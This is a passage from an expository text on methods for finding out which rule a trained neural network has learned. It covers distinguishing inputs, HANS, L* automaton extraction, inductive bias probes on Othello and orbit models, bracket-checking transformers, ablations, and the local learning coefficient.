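Choosing which property to sort the test numbers by requires knowledge of the subject. Charton and Narayanan sorted theirs by remainder after division by powers of 2, and the theory of the Collatz sequence then explained why those groups mattered. If they had sorted by the last decimal digit, they would have found about the same accuracy in every group, because the last decimal digit of an odd number gives no information about its final binary digits beyond the last one.

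The method also needs many correct answers and training that takes little compute. Charton and Narayanan could generate as many labelled examples as they liked, and each of their experiments took a few hours on one machine with an old graphics processor. Lowry-Duda could test a new hypothesis by training another model. Running such short experiments or training a new model for each hypothesis would be impractical with a large language model, and nobody can compute the correct answers to many of the questions people ask one.

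Even with unlimited data, a carelessly drawn sample can suggest a rule that is too simple. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a model to raise one number to the power of another and give the remainder after division by a third. At one stage of training, the model answered 19 for all 10,012 test examples whose correct answer was 91, but only 512 of those examples were distinct. When the researchers removed duplicates and collected more examples, the most common wrong answer was 1, and the model gave 19 only for inputs that came up often.

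The rules also apply only to the kinds of input the researchers tested. About 90% of the numbers in Charton's original training and natural test sets were above 100,000, so his results are little evidence of how those models would handle a pair like 6 and 9. Checking that would require a test set of small numbers.

The method works best when wrong answers carry a lot of information. A wrong Collatz answer is a long number, and its ratio to the correct answer can identify the exact mistake. A model that predicts whether a number is squarefree can give only one wrong answer for each input. The analyst can see which inputs the model gets wrong but not how far off it was, so it is much harder to tell one faulty rule from another.

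## Choosing inputs on which candidate functions disagree

An analyst learns more from yes-or-no answers by choosing the inputs, as in the three-bit example. The analyst lists candidate functions, runs the model on an input where they disagree, and rules out every candidate that the model's answer contradicts. The analyst repeats this until one candidate is left.

### How many inputs it takes

Suppose a model takes seven-bit strings and the analyst believes it copies one of the bits. Testing one bit at a time could take six inputs, but the three inputs 1010101, 0110011 and 0001111 are enough because each position has a different pattern of values across them. For example, a model that copies the fifth bit outputs 1, 0 and 1.

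A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of candidates, so narrowing N candidates to one takes at least log₂ N inputs, or ten for a thousand candidates and twenty for a million. The worst case takes many more. Suppose there are 128 candidates, each of which answers 1 on a different seven-bit string and 0 on all others. Each 0 from the model rules out only one candidate, so the search could take 127 inputs. Searching for a secret trigger that changes a model's behaviour is a problem of this kind.

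These counts apply only if the learned function is on the list. If the model computes the majority of the seven bits, it answers 1 to all three strings above, because each contains four 1s. Copying the seventh bit gives the same answers, so the analyst would report that function instead. Only one of the eight possible answer patterns, three 0s, would show that the learned function is not on the list.

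An easy precaution is to keep testing after only one candidate remains. "Majority" and "seventh bit" disagree on about 34% of strings, so ten more random strings would expose the error about 98.5% of the time. Random strings are much less likely to expose an unlisted function that differs from the surviving candidate on only a few inputs.

### Word overlap in language inference

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. MNLI, a standard data set for this task, labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A model might do well on it by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. *SesameBERT* (2019) notes that MNLI probably has too few exceptions to this rule to stop a model from learning it.

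*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test set of new sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. For example, the premise "The lawyer who thanked the judge left" entails "The lawyer left" but not "The judge left", while the overlap rule predicts entailment for both. HANS tests three versions of the rule. The broadest predicts entailment for any hypothesis made of the premise's words, a narrower one requires the words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the narrowest requires them to form a complete grammatical unit. A model that follows the broadest version will fail the tests for all three.

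HANS combines "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, "non-entailment". If half the pairs are entailments, the overlap rule and guessing both score 50% overall. Scoring each label separately distinguishes them, because the overlap rule gets every entailment right and every non-entailment wrong. BERT did well on MNLI but poorly on HANS, mostly because it answered "entailment" too often.

Earlier researchers tested the same rule by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis. This lowers the overlap but leaves the correct answer unchanged, whereas HANS keeps the overlap complete and varies the correct answer. Researchers call groups of inputs matched in this way contrast sets, and they make similar edits to prompts when studying large language models.

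HANS quickly became a common check, and later language models do much better on such pairs. A high score is now weaker evidence than it was in 2019, because the examples are public and a recent model may have trained on them. HANS also leaves other shortcuts untested. *SesameBERT* mentions one in which a model answers "contradiction" whenever the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not.

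### Random numbers in a counting task

Sometimes the candidates agree on every valid input, so the analyst has to construct inputs that would never occur in normal use. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers to count from one number to another. The intended program outputs the starting number, keeps adding one to the last number until it reaches the end number, and then outputs a stop marker.

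Suppose the task is to count from 20 to 25 and the model has output 20, 21 and 22. The intended program adds one to 22 and gets 23. A different program could add the number of outputs so far (three) to the starting number (20) and also get 23. The two programs agree at every step of a correct sequence. But if a researcher replaces the three outputs with 87, 3 and 61, the intended program gives 62 and the alternative still gives 23.

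Zhou and colleagues ran their models on random sequences of this kind, including sequences longer than any in training. The models almost always began with the starting number and added one to the previous number, whatever came before it. They were less reliable at stopping. Models trained only on short sequences often continued past the end number in long ones, and models that generalised poorly to longer sequences also stopped too early, even at lengths they had trained on. Like the Collatz models, they had learned the arithmetic better than how many times to repeat it.

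An unexpected output on a sequence like 87, 3, 61 is evidence about the algorithm rather than an error, because the designers never intended any particular answer there. That evidence helps to predict errors on valid inputs. Zhou and colleagues think that early stopping explains most of their models' failures at longer lengths.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, replaces the analyst's list with an infinite class of candidates, the finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

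L* relies on a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher reports whether the target accepts a particular string. For an equivalence query, the teacher reports whether a proposed automaton matches the target on all strings and, if not, supplies a counterexample, which is a string on which they differ.

Suppose the target accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Two states are enough, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". L* finds them as follows:

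1. It asks about the empty string, which the target rejects. This gives one state, the starting state.
2. It asks about each one-symbol string. The target rejects 0, so L* assumes for now that reading a 0 leads back to the starting state. The target accepts 1, so reading a 1 must lead to a new state.
3. It extends the string that led to the new state. The target accepts 10, so a 0 seems to leave the new state unchanged, and it rejects 11, so another 1 seems to lead back to the start.
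4. Every state now has a transition for every symbol, so L* proposes the two-state automaton in an equivalence query. The teacher confirms it.

Five membership queries were enough to construct the automaton, but only the equivalence query showed that it was correct. Suppose instead that the trained network accepts strings with *exactly one* 1. It gives the same answers to those five strings, so L* again proposes the odd-number automaton. This time the teacher returns a counterexample such as 111, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects.

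L* records the answers in an observation table. The counterexample shows that the empty string and 11 cannot lead to the same state, because adding a 1 to the empty string gives a string that the network accepts, while adding a 1 to 11 gives one that it rejects. L* therefore adds a column for the answer after an extra 1:

| String | Network's answer | Answer after adding a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | reject | accept |
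| 0 | reject | accept |
| 1 | accept | reject |
| 10 | accept | reject |
| 11 | reject | reject |
| 110 | reject | reject |
| 111 | reject | reject |

The row for 11 matches neither existing state, so L* creates a third one and queries 110 and 111 to find its transitions. The table's three distinct rows now correspond to "no 1s yet", "one 1" and "more than one". L* proposes a three-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

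Learning an automaton is much easier when the learner can choose its queries. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, according to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024). The L* algorithm can find the smallest automaton in time polynomial in the number of states if it can make both membership and equivalence queries.

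### Using a network as the teacher

The analyst can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Nobody knows a practical way to answer an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings, and even a length limit leaves far too many to check. Knowing that the network behaved like an automaton with few states would reduce the work, but that is part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

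The simplest substitute is random sampling. If the network and the proposed automaton agree on 1,000 random strings, the analyst can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 0.3% of strings drawn in the same way. But this test gives little evidence about rare kinds of string. For example, if the alphabet is 26 letters and two brackets, a random ten-symbol string contains correctly closed brackets nested three deep only about once in three million draws.

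*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) gives a better way to check an automaton proposed by L* against a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers called the state vector. The method divides the possible state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. It then looks for a string on which the two automata disagree.

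The network's output on such a string determines which automaton to correct. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the L* automaton and the network classify differently, but the two automata can agree on a string and both be wrong.

Weiss and colleagues compared this method with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets from strings with brackets nested up to 11 deep. In 400 seconds, random sampling produced automata that handled brackets nested two or three deep, while this method reached a depth of eight for both networks. It also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training strings.

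The method gave its clearest results on networks that had learned simple rules. It took under two seconds to recover the intended automaton from each of seven networks trained on small benchmark languages. In 36 of 54 further tests with randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the intended language. One failure shows the weakness of the substitute for equivalence queries, which accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

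Weiss and colleagues could not extract a useful automaton from a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, although the network had scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within a few seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* had built an automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training set was nearly random. They suspect that no small automaton describes what this network learned, but the counterexamples prove that it did not learn the intended function. Random sampling found none of these counterexamples in 400 seconds.

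### Training models to disagree

Another way to find distinguishing inputs is to train several models on the same labelled data and reward them for giving different answers on unlabelled inputs. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity* (2009) describes an early version, in which the training objective includes a term for the models' diversity on unlabelled inputs. The method was meant to make the models' combined prediction, a weighted vote, more accurate.

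*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a two-stage method for finding which function the labels were meant to teach. The first stage trains models that fit the labels but disagree on unlabelled data from the setting where the developer wants to use them. The second stage chooses between these models using a few new labels from that setting. The method performed much better than alternatives on data sets that left the intended function especially unclear.

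In the three-bit example, this procedure might produce "first bit" and "second bit", which fit the four labels and disagree on all four unlabelled strings. But each of the 16 functions that fit the labels, including "majority", has an exact opposite on the unlabelled strings, so the functions form eight pairs with the same amount of disagreement. The reward for disagreement does not favour any of these pairs, so which one the procedure produces depends on the networks' inductive bias.

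These methods find functions that fit the data, but the function that an existing model has learned may not be among them. They help in studying that model mainly by suggesting inputs to test it on. An analyst can run the existing model on inputs where the new models disagree. If its answers match none of theirs, the list of candidate functions is incomplete. This works only if the unlabelled data contains inputs where the new models disagree.

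### Testing how a model extrapolates

All the methods so far test a model on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) propose an "inductive bias probe" that tests how a model learns new tasks. They fine-tune the model (continue its training) on a small data set that many functions fit. The model's answers to other inputs then show which of those functions it favours. They repeat this with many small data sets to check whether the model favours functions that depend on a particular description of the world.

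One of their tests uses the board game Othello. The models had learned to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, and their top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and fine-tuned each model on 100 labelled examples. They did this 100 times and calculated two scores, for which 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

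- The first measures how consistently the model gives the same answer to different move sequences that lead to the same board.
- The second measures how well it avoids treating different boards as if they were the same.

The transformer scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for telling boards apart. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score. Vafa and colleagues then tested another candidate, grouping boards by their legal moves. Consistent with this, the transformer told boards apart less well when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63).

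These scores do not mean that the model had learned nothing about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer.

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planetary orbits, using ten million simulated solar systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Both descriptions can predict where a planet will go next, so accurate predictions do not show which one a model uses.

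They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces from our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a short formula to fit each of five samples of the model's force predictions. It found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the most similar training examples, the same search found Newton's law every time.

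Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas alone don't establish this, because a formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are too inaccurate to follow any short one, the result can easily change with the sample. The results do show that the fine-tuned model's predictions don't follow Newton's law.

### What fine-tuning does to the model

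When a fine-tuned model fails, the original model may have lacked the necessary information, or fine-tuning may have destroyed it by changing the weights. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* found that most methods of fine-tuning a whole network make it much worse at recognising concepts outside the new task.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the network's activations and leaves the network unchanged. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the correlation between predicted and true forces was 0.91 for the probe and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw positions alone reached 0.45, so the network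 had made the force easier to predict linearly.

Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the sun always had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system but not the larger test that produced the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass there.

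Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues studied a network that predicted simulated supernovae badly, and a linear probe could not recover the energy from its activations. After full fine-tuning, the average error in the energy fell from 140% to 18%, apparently because the network had learned the new task during the test.

Vafa and colleagues report some evidence against the objection. They varied the Othello transformer's fine-tuning from 10 to 500 steps. The score for telling boards apart was already low after 10 steps, at 0.59, and rose slightly to 0.63, whereas progressive damage should have lowered it. They also tested three large language models from 2025 without changing any weights, by including ten known force values in the prompt. Most predictions were poor, but these models had not trained on the simulated orbits, and the prompt did not say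 that the values were forces.

A linear probe can succeed even when the information it reads from the activations doesn't affect the model's answers. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself or from information already in the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that a quantity can be easy to read from the activations while accounting for very little of their variation. The two orbit experiments therefore test different things. Internò and colleagues showed that the force can be read from the original network, and Vafa and colleagues showed that fine-tuning did not lead the network to use it.

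Neither result reveals how the original model predicts orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the analyst to specify a candidate. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, considered one that the force tests had left out, namely that a model fits an ellipse to the earlier positions and continues along it. They trained new transformers on simulated orbits and used linear probes to measure how much of the variation in each quantity they could recover:

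| Positions the model can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

The models that saw a long history thus seem closer to Kepler's account of orbits, and those that saw only two positions closer to Newton's. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore weaker evidence for Newton's law. It corresponds to about 83% of the variation, less than Liu and colleagues recovered from models that represented the ellipse much more accurately than the force.

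Liu and colleagues' models received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, whereas the original divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original had learned this only roughly, which would make distances hard to calculate. The original may therefore not fit ellipses either.

The path of a planet that receives a sudden push would distinguish the two candidates, because the planet follows a new ellipse after the push. Once two positions on the new ellipse are available, a model that calculates forces from the latest positions should predict the next one correctly, while a model that fits a single ellipse to the whole history should get it wrong.

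## Bracket-checking models that learn different rules from the same data

Small models that check brackets allow a more controlled experiment than the orbit studies, which tested networks whose rules nobody knew in advance. Researchers can train hundreds of these models on data that fits two rules, find out which rule each one learned by testing it on inputs for which the rules give different answers, and then look for signs of that rule inside the network.

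Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 transformers. Each model reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers yes or no. For a string of length n, let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing brackets. There are two main candidate functions:

- Equal-Count answers yes if o(n) = c(n), so only the totals matter.
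- Nested answers yes if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n. At no point may there be more closing brackets than opening ones so far.

Nested is the ordinary rule for brackets in arithmetic or computer code. If the designers want a bracket checker, Nested is the intended function and Equal-Count is a proxy. The two rules differ only on strings that have as many opening as closing brackets but in which some closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

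| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | training |
| `()()` | yes | yes | training |
| `((()` | no | no | training |
| `()))` | no | no | training |
| `())(` | yes | no | final test only |
| `)()(` | yes | no | final test only |

Of the 16 possible strings of four brackets, both rules accept two and reject ten, and the other four distinguish the rules. Distinguishing strings are also common at greater lengths, making up about 16% of all strings of 20 brackets.

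Li and colleagues left every distinguishing string out of the training data. They used 200,000 different strings of 2 to 40 brackets, half labeled "yes" and half "no", and showed each string to each model five times. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 distinguishing strings. A model's Nested score is the percentage it rejects, so a model that follows the Equal-Count rule scores 0% and one that follows the Nested rule scores 100%.

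### The rules the models learned

The models had one, two or three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues also varied the number of attention heads, the starting weights, the order of the training examples and the weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

Of the 270 models, 66 had a Nested score of 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, but only three rejected every distinguishing string. The researchers grouped the models by how similar their answers were and found one cluster around Equal-Count and another around Nested. They conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than a blend. That conclusion fits the one-layer models well, but the scores of the three-layer models varied widely, and most models in the Nested cluster only approximate the rule.

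The researchers also found a third cluster, which they had not expected. Its 18 models scored about 55%. They gave nearly identical answers to individual strings, so they were not mixing the two rules at random, as the score alone might suggest. They accepted a distinguishing string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, a rule Li and colleagues call First-Symbol. Their score matches the share of test strings that began with a closing bracket, also about 55%.

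These models cannot be using First-Symbol alone on in-distribution strings. Every properly nested string begins with an opening bracket, as do half of the strings labeled "no", so First-Symbol would be right only 75% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore describe it as a heuristic that determines the models' answers only on unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that it comes from a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training but that the model later learned to suppress on in-distribution strings.

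A simpler description is that the models accept a string when it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. This rule fits every training label because it rejects all strings with unequal numbers and accepts all nested ones. The distinguishing strings all have equal numbers, so the rule's output on them depends only on the first bracket. Apart from a few errors, this function accounts for everything the 18 models did. The vestigial-circuit hypothesis is then about how the function arose and how the network computes it.

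Some evidence supports that history. All 18 models were among the 30 with one layer and no weight decay. Every one-layer model with weight decay ended up with Equal-Count, as if the penalty had removed a check that the training data did not require. Many one-layer models that ended up with Equal-Count also had a Nested score of about 55% earlier in training.

Depth had a large effect on which rule a model learned. None of the one-layer models learned Nested. Two-layer models tended towards it most strongly, and only 2% had a Nested score below 20%. Three-layer models could learn either rule. Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in models with one or three layers but Nested in models with two, so it does not push every network towards the same "simplest" rule. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference.

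The Nested score also depended on chance. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training examples moved it by more than 90 percentage points.

### Attention heads that track violations

The distinguishing strings show which rule a model follows, but an analyst does not always have such strings. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether they could identify the rule from a network's activations on in-distribution strings.

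The researchers looked at how the attention heads at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer, divide their attention among the earlier positions. They call a position a violation if the string has more closing than opening brackets up to and including that point. In `())(`, the surplus of opening brackets after each symbol is 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the third position is a violation. Every distinguishing string contains at least one violation.

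A head tracks violations on a string if its attention to every violation is above some threshold and its attention to every other position is below it, or the other way round. Li and colleagues count a head as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Nearly all such heads are either violation-detecting or sign-matching. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise gives more to the other positions.

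| String | Surplus of opening brackets | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | positions 3 and 4 | positions 3 and 4 |
| `)(((` | −1, 0, 1, 2 | position 1 | positions 2, 3 and 4 |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | position 3 | positions 1, 2 and 4 |

The strings `()))` and `)(((` have unequal totals, so the training data includes strings like them, and analysts can identify both types of head without any distinguishing strings. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

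### Predicting the rule

Equal-Count does not depend on where violations occur, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model has learned Nested. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head had a Nested score above 50%. The absence of such a head is weaker evidence against Nested, because about a third of the models that scored above 50% did not have one.

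The researchers also tested predictions on models they had set aside. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen Nested model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | New models with settings already seen | New models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
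| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen models with the same depth and weight decay, knowing those settings was more useful than looking inside the network. For unseen combinations of the two, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped. This second test is also harder because it leaves out one-layer models, which never have hierarchical heads and never learn Nested.

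The five general statistics include the average position of a head's attention in the string and the head's largest attention weight. None of them refers to violations, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The attention patterns clearly carry information about the rule, but accurate prediction does not show that "tracks violations" is the best description of what the heads do.

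### Models that turn statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters each, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. Each model had learned to turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

Two rules fit this example. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. These were the same word in all the training sentences, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

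The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of their attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. Of those 59, 76% followed the hierarchical rule on the distinguishing sentences, and this group made up 85% of all the models that did so. That works out to about 45 of the 59 models with such a head, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one.

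The head is therefore a modest clue. About two-thirds of all the models followed the hierarchical rule, so always guessing "hierarchical" would be right 67% of the time, and using the head would raise that to about 72%. The pattern is also harder to interpret than in the bracket models. The main auxiliary was always the first one in the in-distribution sentences, so a head that attends to it there could equally well be attending to whichever auxiliary comes first.

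### Removing the attention patterns

A head that tracks violations could be part of the mechanism that applies Nested, or it could just tend to occur alongside it. To find out, Li and colleagues flattened the attention in each bracket model, making every head attend equally to all the positions available to it, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can generate properly nested strings of any length even with uniform attention.

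Flattening lowered the Nested score in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help to apply the rule, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. Both types of head are more common in models that follow Nested, so the presence of sign-matching heads predicts that a model follows the rule even though those heads interfere with it.

Flattening every head at once does not isolate any one head's effect, but the researchers found the same pattern, with smaller changes, when they flattened one head at a time. They also found it when they replaced each head's attention with its average over the test strings.

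How the researchers classified the heads matters more. The opposite effects appeared when they sorted heads by behaviour on the distinguishing strings, but when they used behaviour on in-distribution strings instead, ablation tended to lower the Nested score for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on in-distribution strings switched to favouring violations on the distinguishing ones. The clearest examples of heads that predict Nested but work against it therefore come from a classification that already uses the unfamiliar distinguishing strings.

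A higher Nested score means only that a model rejects more of the distinguishing strings, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. But accuracy on in-distribution strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so these models still accepted nearly all the properly nested ones.

This small drop could also mislead an analyst who tested only in-distribution strings. They would conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter, although removing them can considerably change a model's answers to distinguishing strings. Across models, the correlation between the changes in accuracy on the two kinds of string was just 0.24. It may be weak partly by chance, since 0.6% of a 1,000-string test is only six strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that make up for the lost attention on in-distribution strings but are unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that an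 ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

Ablation had no clear effect in the question-forming models. Removing the attention pattern from the relevant heads in all 59 models changed their average score on the distinguishing sentences by less than one percentage point, and every model kept its perfect in-distribution accuracy. The heads may play no part in choosing the auxiliary, or other parts of the network may compensate when the heads are ablated.

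### Prediction and causal tests

Many researchers judge an explanation of a network by intervening on the parts it mentions. Causal scrubbing, for instance, involves overwriting whatever is irrelevant according to the explanation and checking whether the model behaves the same way. Li and colleagues propose judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's answers to unseen inputs. In their view, "this model represents nesting" is a useful scientific description if it yields correct predictions, even if no single component implements nesting.

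They point out that other sciences rely on correlations too. Geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without editing any genes. Editing a gene can also disturb unrelated processes and give a misleading result. Flattening a head's attention could similarly disrupt parts of the network unrelated to the proposed mechanism. A reliable warning is valuable to someone deciding where a model is safe to use, even if it doesn't identify the cause.

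Wen and colleagues give another reason not to rely on individual heads. They trained small transformers to generate nested strings from 40 different random starts. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed between models almost as much as randomly generated patterns would. Most of the patterns did not resemble the one that earlier researchers had treated as the natural solution. Inserting a matched pair of brackets should not change what may come later, and models that came closer to this ideal did better on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. This property of the whole computation was more informative than the attention patterns.

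Causal tests are useful because a correlation may disappear when conditions change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by predicting whether an eight-billion-parameter language model would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The researchers already knew which activations carried the results of the comparisons. They copied these activations from a new question into the model's processing of other questions and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If so, they predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly.

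On ordinary questions, the causal method scored 0.907 on the same scale as the bracket predictions, while a probe trained on the last word of the prompt scored 0.955. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe's score fell to 0.627 and the causal method's to 0.856. The causal method gave the best predictions in eight of ten such tests.

Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two groups predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which questions a single model would get wrong, which required knowing part of its mechanism first. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned, using a correlation they could establish only with a large population of similar models. An analyst with one large language model usually has neither that knowledge of its mechanism nor a population of similar models.

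Prediction is a hard standard to meet in practice. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

### The local learning coefficient

The attention patterns help identify the rule a model has learned, but they do not explain why training produces one rule rather than another. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) offers an explanation based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

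The explanation starts from how much a solution's weights can vary without spoiling its fit. Let w* be the weights of a trained model, and let the loss be a number that measures how badly given weights fit the data. Around w* there is a region of weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the loss at w*. Call its volume vol(ε). The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller:

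λ(w*) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], as ε approaches 0

If halving the tolerance halves the volume, the LLC is 1. If it cuts the volume to a quarter, the LLC is 2.

Two models can have the same number of weights but different LLCs. Suppose each has two weights, a and b, and a best solution at zero. If the loss is a² + b², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then divides its area by √2, so the LLC is 1/2. The second solution is less tightly constrained. In this theory, a solution with a lower LLC is simpler, whatever the number of parameters.

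Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC by taking many small, noisy training steps around the trained weights and measuring how far the average loss rises above the loss at those weights.

### How the LLC affects which rule wins

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it on the training data to give a posterior. The posterior probability of a rule depends on how well the rule fits and on how much volume its good solutions occupy. For solutions A and B and n training examples, the posterior odds are:

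log(P_A / P_B) = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + smaller terms

Here L_A and L_B are the average losses per example, and the logarithms are natural. If both solutions fit equally well, the first term is zero and the solution with the lower LLC is favoured.

Suppose that Equal-Count and Nested have the same loss on 200,000 examples and that Equal-Count's LLC is lower by 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. The natural logarithm of 200,000 is about 12.2, so the log odds are 0.5 × 12.2 = 6.1. The odds in favour of Equal-Count are e^6.1, or about 447 to 1.

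If the LLCs differed by 0.1, the odds would be only 3.4 to 1. The formula's smaller terms could outweigh that, because they can change the odds by a factor of about 12 or more at this sample size. The formula is therefore most informative when the LLCs are clearly different.

It is also very sensitive to the loss. If Nested's loss were 0.00003 lower per example, the first term would be −6, cancelling almost all of Equal-Count's advantage. Two models that are both 100% accurate can easily differ by that much, since the loss also depends on how much probability they assign to the correct answers.

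### Whether ordinary training behaves like Bayesian inference

The formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. To apply the formula to trained models, Wang and Murfet assume that SGD tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

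The most direct support comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020), which estimated how often SGD arrived at particular functions that fit the training data and compared these frequencies with the functions' Bayesian probabilities. Bayesian probability was the main factor in how often SGD found a function, although settings such as batch size and learning rate also made some difference.

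A mathematical argument also supports the assumption. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that, with small steps and small batches, SGD resembles a random process that settles into a form of Bayesian posterior. This requires the noise in the steps to change slowly as the weights change and to be about equally strong in every direction.

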